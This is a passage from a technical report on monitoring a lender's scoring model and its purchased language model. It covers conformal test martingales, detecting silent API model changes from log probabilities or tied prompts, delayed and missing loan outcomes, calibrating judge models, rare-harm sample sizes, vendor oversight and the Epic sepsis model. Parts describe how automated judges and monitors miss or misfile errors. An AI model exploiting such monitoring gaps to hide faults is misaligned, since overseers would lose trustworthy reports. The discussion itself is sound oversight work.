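Without a shift, p averages 1/2, so the bets are fair and the money does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, even if monitoring runs forever. The lender can therefore check the total after every file and stop at any time. After a shift, the money can grow quickly. If every new file ranked at 0.8, it would pass $20 after 12 files, since 1.3¹² ≈ 23. In an experiment with a known change point, *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) reports growth to about 10⁷⁰.

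This procedure is called a conformal test martingale. "Conformal" refers to the ranking and "martingale" to the fair bets. A confidence sequence gives similar protection for an estimate, such as the share of referrals. It is a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout monitoring, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has that chance only at one planned moment.

In the original version, each new file joins the pool against which later files are ranked. After a shift, shifted files accumulate in the pool and stop looking unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that this problem is worst for early changes. In the experiments in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), these martingales could not detect a shift that was present from the first observation. When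 a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percent came soon after the start, only a small fraction of runs detected it.

The remedy is a fixed reference sample, such as the files from the lender's validation. But a fixed sample is an estimate of normal conditions, and a gambler could profit from its errors even if nothing had changed. Liu and colleagues therefore use a method from earlier work that taxes every bet in proportion to the possible error. With 1,000 reference files, that error is at most about 0.043 with 95% confidence, so the gambler makes money only if the average rank differs from 1/2 by more than this. The overall chance of a false alarm is then a little under 10%, with 5% from the bets and most of another 5% from the chance that the reference sample is unusually unrepresentative.

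The tax slowly drains the gambler's money during a long period without a shift, and the gambler then has to win it back. In a simulation where scores jumped by one standard deviation, the earlier method took a median of 24 observations to detect a jump at the start and 216 to detect one after 4,000 normal observations. Liu and colleagues split the initial dollar among many gamblers, with one starting at each observation, so some money is always untouched when the shift arrives. In a test on photographs with 1,000 reference images, the corruption began after 8,000 clean images. Their method took a median of 51 more images to detect it, and the earlier method took 245.

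Liu and colleagues prove that a monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms must require stronger evidence to raise an alarm as time passes, and that its detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the shift. CUSUM's delay does not grow, because it has no lifetime limit on false alarms. CUSUM is probably the better choice for a lender that can investigate one false alarm a year. A lifetime limit is worth the delay when an alarm has serious automatic consequences, such as suspending a model.

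### When the reference period moves too

A lender may also compare each month with the one before, so that old data don't make every month look abnormal, but this can miss slow change. Suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 44% over two years. With two bins, the PSI between neighbouring months never exceeds 0.001, and with 1,700 applications a month, a chi-square test wouldn't flag any month either. Yet the PSI between the first and last months is 0.27, above the customary limit for a significant change.

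A fixed reference period would reveal the drift, but if the lender deliberately starts serving more self-employed customers, the alarm will stay on permanently. The practical solution is to compare new data with both recent months, to catch sudden jumps, and the validation data, to catch slow drift. Unlike a reference period that updates automatically every month, the fixed period should be replaced only by a recorded decision, ideally after a new validation.

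### Has the language model changed?

The lender can use fixed test prompts to tell whether a shift in its drafts comes from the files or from the model. If it sends the same 40 old files to the language model every week, any change in the answers beyond random variation comes from the supplier or from the lender's own settings. If those answers are stable while the live drafts change, the applications have probably changed.

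The lender has to allow for this variation. If each file has an 18% chance of getting a different rating from the baseline even when the model hasn't changed, about 7 of the 40 ratings will differ in an ordinary week, and 12 or more will differ in about 4% of weeks. *RADE* points out that counting changed outcomes misses changes in content that leave the outcome the same. For example, a draft might still rate the borrower "Medium" but no longer mention a missed payment. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the answers for correctness, and testing each update on a new set of shifted cases as well as the fixed set.

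Early work of this kind was expensive. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which drew attention to the problem but tested models that are now long out of date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this approach took thousands of queries and compared openly different versions. It therefore could not show whether a supplier had silently changed a model that was supposed to stay the same. A later project, DailyBench, ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

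A narrower test checks whether two interfaces serve the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used an MMD test to compare the text of the replies. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical modification about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. The lender can't repeat this comparison if its supplier keeps the weights secret. It can only compare the model's current answers with earlier ones, and Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine suppliers published information that would let an outsider verify which version was running.

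Log probabilities make the comparison much cheaper. With each token, some suppliers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these values. They repeat this several times on each of two dates, average each token's log probability by date, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then use a permutation test to test whether the difference exceeds normal server noise.

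The comparison of this method with two others used 290 modified versions of five small open models. AUROC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test on 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
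| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Starting in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No supplier confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers compared neighbouring windows of 24 hourly samples and counted only very large jumps, so they would have missed gradual changes. The method also needs suppliers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, did so.

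*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences on the servers decide which token appears, so the answer varies between the two. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the same answer then appears every time. Three identical answers to one such prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model with an even tie gives them 25% of the time. Three identical answers to each of five prompts would happen by chance only 0.1% of the time. On modified open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the best alternative that used only text reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

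The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days against a fixed reference sample and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the supplier redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the endpoints checked were inexpensive, so the rate of change may not apply to a leading supplier's main models. In a related search, about a quarter of the endpoints had no usable tied prompts.

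Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's serving systems in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If requests reached faulty servers at random at that rate, 15 daily test requests would have a 93% chance of including at least one bad answer. But the other answers would look normal, so the daily average would barely move. A CUSUM on the share of odd answers would be more likely to catch such a fault, because it adds up small daily excesses.

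These one-token tests can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may make no difference to a loan assessment. They can also miss changes that matter, such as a new limit on the length of replies, which leaves the first token unchanged. The lender could therefore run a one-token test every hour and the 40 old files every week, and rerun the files immediately whenever the hourly test detects a change. The lender still needs correct answers for those files to find out whether the new drafts are worse.

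## How can errors be measured when the right answer comes late or never?

A shift in inputs or outputs does not measure harm. Engineers often use input drift as a stand-in for lost accuracy, but Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that the two are only weakly correlated. A model could lose a whole group of data columns with little effect, while a short delay in updating one other variable could do serious damage. At the lender, applications from a new region could double without raising the error rate if the scoring model does equally well on them. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. The default rate among the lender's self-employed borrowers rose from 8% to 14%, which could happen without any change in their application forms.

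The lender needs right answers to measure errors directly. It gets them for the scoring model after a year, and only for applicants who got a loan. It gets none for the language model unless someone grades the drafts. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good reference answers among the barriers to monitoring deployed AI.

### Outcomes that arrive late

When outcomes arrive late, the lender learns how its model performed on last year's applicants rather than current ones. Delay also distorts the measured default rate, because loans end at different times. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 three-year loans, of which 100 will eventually default. After one year, 40 borrowers have defaulted, 160 have repaid early and 800 are still paying. Among the 200 loans that have ended, the default rate is 20%, twice the true rate of 10%. If the lender instead counts every unfinished loan as good, the rate is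 4%.

Late outcomes limit what researchers can conclude from one of the best-known public datasets, which comes from the US online lender LendingClub. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* describes models trained on loans from 2013 and tested on loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting all the predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale removed 64 to 93% of that gap, so borrowers in general seem to have become riskier. But the dataset includes only loans that had already ended, and the 2016 loans may have had less time to end. Because the dataset doesn't record loan lengths or the date of the last update, the researchers could not tell how much of the rise was real.

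They also tested how large a concept shift had to be for them to notice it. They changed some of the 2016 outcomes according to a rule, then compared the old model with one trained on the altered data. The comparison showed the shift clearly only when the rule changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for one of the three types of model. A smaller concept shift could therefore go unnoticed even after every outcome is known.

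The lender can avoid the distortion by comparing loans of the same age. If 1.0% of last spring's borrowers had missed two payments by their fourth month and 1.8% of this spring's have, the lender gets a warning eight months before the full result. This works only if early missed payments lead to default as often as they used to. They did not in 2020, when many borrowers could postpone payments.

### Outcomes that never arrive

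A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured the effect of this with data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused, and 66% of them fell that far behind. Monedo used to accept roughly 20 to 40% of applicants, so if the two groups are otherwise comparable, between 73% and 84% of those it refused would have fallen that far behind.

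Missing outcomes for refused applicants distort outcomes analysis. The default rate among accepted borrowers understates the average risk across all applicants, which matters if the lender plans to relax its limits. A test on accepted borrowers also overstates how well the model performs on all applicants. If a group that the lender refuses becomes safer, the lender will have no repayment records that show it.

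One remedy is to give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. This is valid if the lender based its decisions only on recorded information. Suppose instead that loan officers refused self-employed applicants who gave evasive answers by phone, and nobody recorded the answers. The accepted self-employed applicants default at 8%, and the refused ones would have defaulted at 20%. Their records look alike, so reweighting estimates a default rate of 8% for both groups. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of applicant the lender has always refused, because no accepted borrowers resemble them.

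Kozodoi and colleagues instead use an earlier score to give each rejected applicant a probability of default, then draw a random outcome with that probability. They calculate the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together and average the results over many draws. Using this method to choose acceptance rates raised estimated profit by about 8%. However, the probabilities come from an old model, so if a concept shift has affected rejected applicants, the method will reproduce the old model's mistake.

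The most direct evidence comes from lending to a few applicants whom the model would refuse. If a lender made 200 such loans of $5,000 each, and 30% defaulted with a loss of 60% of the money on each, the experiment would cost $180,000. It would estimate the default rate to within about 6 percentage points. Because defaults also harm borrowers, there is good reason to keep the loans small and choose applicants just below the cut-off, but the lender would then learn little about those far below it.

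### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

While it waits for outcomes, the lender can estimate current accuracy from old ones. One method, called importance weighting, gives each past case the weight

w(x) = P_now(x) / P_then(x).

If the self-employed share of applicants has risen from 20% to 40%, each past self-employed applicant gets a weight of 2 and each salaried one a weight of 60/80 = 0.75. The weighted average of past errors is the expected error for the new mix of applicants. When there are too many variables to count cases this way, an analyst can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and derive the weights from its probabilities.

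The method assumes that every kind of current case also occurred in the past, and that the relation between inputs and right answers, P(y|x), has not changed. Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate is less precise if cases that were rare in the past are more common now. If the self-employed had made up only 1% of past applicants, each would now get a weight of 40, and 10,000 past cases would give about as much information as 600 unweighted ones.

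Leest and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers became less active. In another, their behaviour did not change, but a failed database join set the recorded activity of a random half of them to zero. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations that the model predicts with the share of its warnings that are correct. They also tried optimal transport, which matches current cases to past ones and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same. The table gives the average error of each estimate of F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

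| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data feed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when only behaviour changed, but after the data fault it was worse than assuming no change. The fault resembled a concept shift because zero activity in the model's inputs no longer meant that a customer had lost interest. When both changes occurred, neither method was more accurate than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore recreate the known data fault in old cases and then reweight them. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it requires logs that show which part of the data feed broke. For example, if a lender's payroll feed fails, the lender could blank out the same incomes in last year's files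 and measure how much worse the scoring model does.

The other method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier that gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90% should be right about 90% of the time, if its probabilities are accurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, so analysts first adjust the probabilities on past cases until average confidence matches actual accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single adjustment works badly when one answer is rare, because models tend to be too confident about the common answer and not confident enough about the rare one. The paper's tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each answer and combines several measures of it. It can also estimate measures other than accuracy, which would matter to the lender because a model that predicted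 repayment for everyone would be useless but right about 97% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks. In real-world classification tasks, its estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods. But the tests used photographs and medical images, and the shifts came mainly from how the images were taken. A different scanner changes the picture without changing the patient's disease, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would handle a concept shift.

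Estimating errors from the model's confidence is likely to fail when default rates change, because the confidence doesn't change with them. The lender's scoring model gave self-employed borrowers an 8% chance of default, and so a 92% chance of repaying, even when only 86% repaid. Importance weighting fails too, because it applies the old default rate to the new number of self-employed applicants. A better algorithm can't remove this limit if it uses only current inputs, the model and old outcomes, because two economies with identical applicants but different current default rates would give the lender identical data, and therefore the same estimate.

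These methods are still useful for forecasting the effects of an input shift, as long as the lender later checks the forecasts against real outcomes. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual shifts, along with the uncertainty of the estimate, and supplements the estimate with a limited number of newly obtained right answers.

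### Grading generated text

The lender can measure the language model's errors by asking credit officers to grade a random sample of its drafts. Grading only drafts that drew complaints would exaggerate the error rate. If officers grade 400 drafts and find serious errors in 16, the estimated rate is 4%, plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points. The officers also need a written definition of a serious error, or a change of graders could look like a change in the model.

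People who check for rare errors miss some of them. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025) cites psychological research finding that people who watch for rare failures lose concentration and begin to rely on the automated answer. The lender can measure how often its officers miss errors by adding drafts with planted errors to the sample. If officers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, they miss about 10%, and the estimate of 4% should rise to about 4.4%. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so even 4.4% could be too low.

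Breeden, who runs a risk-modelling company, recommends a judge model that checks sampled outputs and passes doubtful ones to people. He advises having the judge compare each output with a list of statements that ought to be true, rather than asking it broad questions such as whether a message is ethical. For the lender, the statements could include "The income in the draft matches the payslips" and "The draft mentions every missed payment."

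Automated checks can miss most of the problems that people find. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated quality check with a full human review of test conversations for an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that people had confirmed. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the check marked none of the conversations as failed.

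The judge model detected more problems than the low figures suggest. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the scoring sheet had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, the judge filed 113 under tone of voice. The check that could block a release did not use these scores, and it failed a conversation only after a technical breakdown or the violation of a fixed rule. The samples are small and come from one company, so the percentages probably don't apply elsewhere, but the faults are easy to reproduce. If the lender's scoring sheet had no category for missing information, its judge could flag an omitted debt without affecting the monthly error rate.

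Judge models also need checks, because they may share blind spots with the models they grade. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) recommends a separate validation file for the judge, with defined criteria, a comparison with expert reviewers and a record of changes. The article also advises validators to run a system repeatedly and report how much the scores vary. In its example, an average score of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04 passes a threshold of 0.85. But if scores are normally distributed, about 23% of runs would fall below that threshold.

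### Correcting a judge model's count

Suppose a judge model flags 6% of the lender's drafts. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the judge misses some errors and flags some good drafts. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of real errors that the judge catches (its sensitivity), and c the share of good drafts that it clears (its specificity). As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for judge models in general, the flagged share q then comes from two groups:

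q = s · e + (1 − c) · (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, first published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates:

e = (q − (1 − c)) / (s − (1 − c))

The formula requires the judge to do better than guessing, so that it flags bad drafts more often than good ones. If officers have found that the lender's judge catches 80% of real errors and clears 97% of good drafts, the true rate is

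(0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 3.9%.

Among 20,000 drafts a year, the judge would flag 1,200, of which about 620 would contain errors and about 580 would be good. It would miss about 160 other drafts with errors. This judge's flagged share overstates the true error rate when that rate is below 13% and understates it when it is above 13%, so the flagged share changes less than the true error rate does.

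The values of s and c are estimates too. To obtain them, people grade a calibration set, and the lender compares their grades with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is approximately

√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − e)² · c(1 − c)/m_good + e² · s(1 − s)/m_bad ) / (s + c − 1),

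where n is the number of drafts that the judge graded, and m_good and m_bad are the numbers of good and bad drafts in the calibration set. With 20,000 judged drafts and a calibration set of 200 good and 100 bad ones, the result is 3.9% plus or minus 3.0 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the good drafts, because a small error in the 3% false-alarm rate affects nearly every draft. With 2,000 good drafts, the margin shrinks to 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the grading work, which here recommends about six good drafts for each bad one.

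Human grading alone may give a more precise estimate for the same effort. At an error rate of 3.9%, officers would need to read about 2,600 random drafts to find 100 bad ones. Those grades alone would measure the error rate to within 0.7 percentage points. If the lender instead used the grades to calibrate the judge and then had the judge grade 20,000 drafts, the margin would be about 1.0 percentage point. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark on which people choose between two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they assessed. However, none of the seven judges they examined would have given a more precise result than human grading alone with the same number of human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge did give a more precise result.

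A judge can still help find individual errors. About half of the drafts it flags contain an error, compared with one in 26 of all drafts, so officers who want to correct mistakes before a loan decision should read the flagged drafts first. The judge would save work on measuring the error rate only if the lender reused one calibration for many months.

### When the judge's error rates change

Reusing a calibration assumes that s and c stay the same. Suppose the supplier of the judge model updates it, and it now clears 95% of good drafts instead of 97%. The flagged share becomes

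0.80 × 3.9% + 0.05 × 96.1% ≈ 7.9%,

although the monitored model has not changed. With the old calibration, the lender would calculate an error rate of 6.4% and might start investigating the wrong model. Informa Connect lists a change of judge among the events that call for a new validation, "because the ruler moved". The lender can keep several hundred drafts that officers have already graded and give them to the judge after every update. On 500 good drafts, this update would raise the number of false alarms from about 15 to about 25.

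The judge's error rates can also change when the monitored model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a judge's quality as J = s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In mathematics, the judge model Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, had a similar gap in biology, so the gap can't be due only to the judge and the monitored model belonging to the same family. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models produced a confident result that wrongly ranked the more accurate model below the other.

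A supplier's update could affect the lender in the same way. Suppose the updated language model's true error rate rises from 3.9% to 6%, but its mistakes are subtler, so the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 80%. The flagged share is then 0.50 × 6% + 0.03 × 94% ≈ 5.8%, slightly below the earlier 6%. The monitor would show a small improvement even though the share of bad drafts had risen by about half.

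Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains unbiased when the true error rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's results are a strong reason not to assume this after a model change, but researchers sometimes have to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. The model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8% on 164 calibration pairs, but none of these pairs came from two human reviewers. The researchers called the assumption that the same error rates applied to such pairs "plausible but untested".

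A safer method for the lender is to have officers grade a small random sample every month and use the judge only to adjust the result. The estimator PPI++, which Fiedler found more reliable in simulations, works this way:

estimated error rate = officers' rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate on all drafts − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ depends on how closely the judge agrees with the officers, and is about 0.5 for the lender's original judge. Suppose officers find errors in 5% of this month's sample, while the judge flags 7% of the sample and 6% of all drafts. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate falls to 5% + 0.5 × (6% − 7%) = 4.5%. With this judge, the adjusted estimate needs about 40% less human grading to be as precise as an estimate from human grading alone. If the judge deteriorates, this reduction shrinks, but the fresh human grades keep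 the estimate close to the truth.

Participants in the NIST workshops also asked how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring, which Rao and colleagues list as an open question. The case for some fresh human grading seems strong when measuring an overall error rate. How much is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error would do. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge that never flags anything gives the lender no basis for a correction, because its count stays at zero whether errors are rare or common.

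### How many checks a rare harm needs

Some errors are serious enough that even one in 10,000 drafts would be too many. An example is a draft that mixes in another applicant's criminal record. If the true rate is r and checks are independent, the chance of finding no failures in n checks is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

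By the rule of three, if officers check 300 drafts and find no such failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 checks without a failure. The lender produces 20,000 drafts a year, so this would take 18 months even if officers read every draft, and the supplier might replace the model several times in that period.

A safe model can also fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of finding no failures in 30,000 checks is about 22%. After one failure, the lender needs about 47,000 checks in total to establish the same bound. If officers notice only 80% of such failures, the lender needs 37,500 checks instead of 30,000, even when they find no failures.

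Automated checks are cheaper, but only independent checks count under the rule. Running 1,000 files 30 times each produces 30,000 drafts but provides little evidence about an error that occurs only with an unusual kind of file. A judge model must also be accurate. If it catches 80% of these failures, it too needs 37,500 clean checks, and a false-alarm rate of 3% would leave people with more than 1,000 flagged drafts to read.

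The lender can reduce the number of checks if it knows where a harm can occur. Suppose a draft can include another person's criminal record only when two applicants share a name, which happens in 5% of files. Officers could check 1,500 drafts from those files. If they find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,500 = 0.2% of those drafts, or 0.05 × 0.2% = 1 in 10,000 of all drafts. This bound assumes that the failure can't happen in the other 95% of files, so officers should check some of those too, although a few hundred clean ones would rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

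## Who can challenge a model that an outside supplier controls?

The lender can tell its own developers to fix errors in its scoring model, but the people who could fix the language model work for the supplier, which has many other customers. Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed. Four kinds of reviewer could offer some of this.

| Reviewer | Access | Skill | Who pays | Power to force a change |
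|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's validators | The lender's files, drafts and grades, but not the weights or training data | Know lending, may know little about language models | The lender | Can restrict or stop the lender's use, but can't change the model |
| The supplier's own reviewers | Potentially everything, including weights and training records | Know the model, but not the lender's policy | The supplier | Can change the model if managers listen |
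| An outside evaluator | Whatever the supplier agrees to show | Knows how to test AI models, but usually not lending | The supplier, donors or customers | Mainly publicity |
| A bank supervisor | The lender's records, and those of some companies that serve banks | Knows banks' controls; knowledge of AI varies | Often fees that banks must pay | Strong over the lender, weak over the supplier |

Nobody in the table clearly meets all three conditions for the language model itself. The lender's validators can meet them for the lender's use of it, because the lender decides what officers must check and whether to keep buying the service. Their power depends on the lender having another model ready, because managers will probably reject a recommendation to drop the supplier if it means going back to writing every assessment by hand.

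### What a bank must do for a model it buys

In the vendor section of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve says the principles of model risk management "remain applicable" even though a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and past performance. It should also validate the model, or have an outside party do so, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The results can justify an overlay, which is the bank's own correction to the model's output. For example, if a purchased credit score underestimated defaults among self-employed borrowers, the lender could raise the estimate for that group without waiting for the supplier.

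A bank that customises a bought model should also document, justify and evaluate its adjustments. The lender customised the language model with its own instructions, policy manual and search tool, all of which the validators can inspect in full. If the lender hires consultants to test the model, it still has to oversee their work.

This section covers a bought credit score, but it applies to the language model only by analogy because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. The analogy works well for monitoring, which needs only inputs, outputs and correct answers, but less well for understanding the design. A validator can ask why a credit score penalises a short credit history, but even the supplier's engineers may not be able to explain why a language model left a missed payment out of one draft.

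### Tests that need no access to the model

The lender can test the language model on past files for which officers have agreed on the right assessment. It should keep these files out of the supplier's training data, because a later version could otherwise do well by memorising the answers. The lender can also write stress cases, such as a file with a missing payslip, two documents that give different incomes, or an income in a foreign currency.

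A lender can use some stress cases without knowing the right answer. Suppose it makes two copies of each of 500 files, identical except that one has a name more common among men and the other a name more common among women. The model rates the two copies differently for 90 of the files. Random variation alone could cause that many differences, but they should favour each name about equally often. If the man's copy gets the better rating 60 times and the woman's 30, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

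Comparison with a rival model can cover far more files than officers could read. The lender sends each file to a second supplier's model and has officers read the cases where the two disagree. Suppose each model is wrong about whether the applicant has missed a payment in 4% of 20,000 files, or 800 files. The number of errors that the comparison reveals depends on how often both models are wrong about the same file:

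| | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Files on which the models disagree | 1,536 | 800 |
| The bought model's errors that the comparison reveals | 768 | 400 |
| Errors on which both models agree | 32 | 400 |

Here both models are as inaccurate as before, although fewer disagreements may look like better performance. Officers therefore need to read some files on which the models agree. A random sample of 300 such files would contain about six errors in the second case and probably none or one in the first. Running a second model also gives the lender a tested replacement, which strengthens the validators' position.

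None of these tests shows what data the supplier trained the model on or why the model makes a particular mistake. A validator who finds that the model misreads one bank's statements can't check the training data to predict which other banks' statements it will misread. Repeating the same test prompts over time can show that the model has changed, but not what the supplier changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

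Hospitals have shown how much customers can learn about a model without the supplier's code. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, but each hospital had the scores and could see which patients developed sepsis.

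In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the scores from Epic's model for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with clinical records, which showed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

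*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for such gaps. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Developers had also compared its scores with labels that did not come from clinical criteria. The lender could have a similar problem if its supplier counted as correct every draft that an officer accepted, because officers sometimes accept drafts with errors.

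Results elsewhere differed from Michigan's. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside studies of the first version found values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital therefore could not rely on the supplier's figure or on another hospital's.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, with the first version running silently on the same patients. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86,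 so its figures were now close to those from outside testing.

The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, 74 to 87% of the flagged encounters were false alarms. The study left out 10 to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because Epic advised against using scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, so the results don't show how well the model detects those cases.

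The researchers had the skill and data to challenge the model, but they couldn't make Epic replace it or make other hospitals stop using it. In August 2025, four years after the first study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version. The lender's position is harder in one respect, because its officers have to grade drafts to establish the right answers and finish before the supplier changes the model again.

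### Contract terms

A contract can give the lender some of the control that testing can't. The most useful term is probably one that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version of the model available under a dated name. The clause should cover hidden instructions and other settings as well as the weights. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the lender also needs notice of changes and a period in which it can use both versions.

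That overlap makes testing more precise. Suppose both versions draft assessments for the same 200 past files. The old version makes serious errors in 12 and the new one in 22. Both make serious errors in 8 of the same files, which leaves 4 where only the old version does and 14 where only the new one does. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. If the lender had tested each version on a different set of 200 files and found the same error rates, the evidence that the new version is worse would be weaker, because equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

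Audit rights let the lender inspect the supplier's records or have someone else do it. A small lender may lack both the bargaining power to get these rights and the skill to use them, but several of the supplier's customers could share one assessor. A more modest contract term would entitle the lender to the supplier's test results and notices of serious faults. The 2011 US guidance told banks to expect test results from vendors and to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable.

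Even with a fixed-version clause, the lender should keep sending its test prompts, because it usually can't verify which version is running. If the answers change, the contract gives the lender grounds to demand an explanation, and perhaps to leave without a penalty.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

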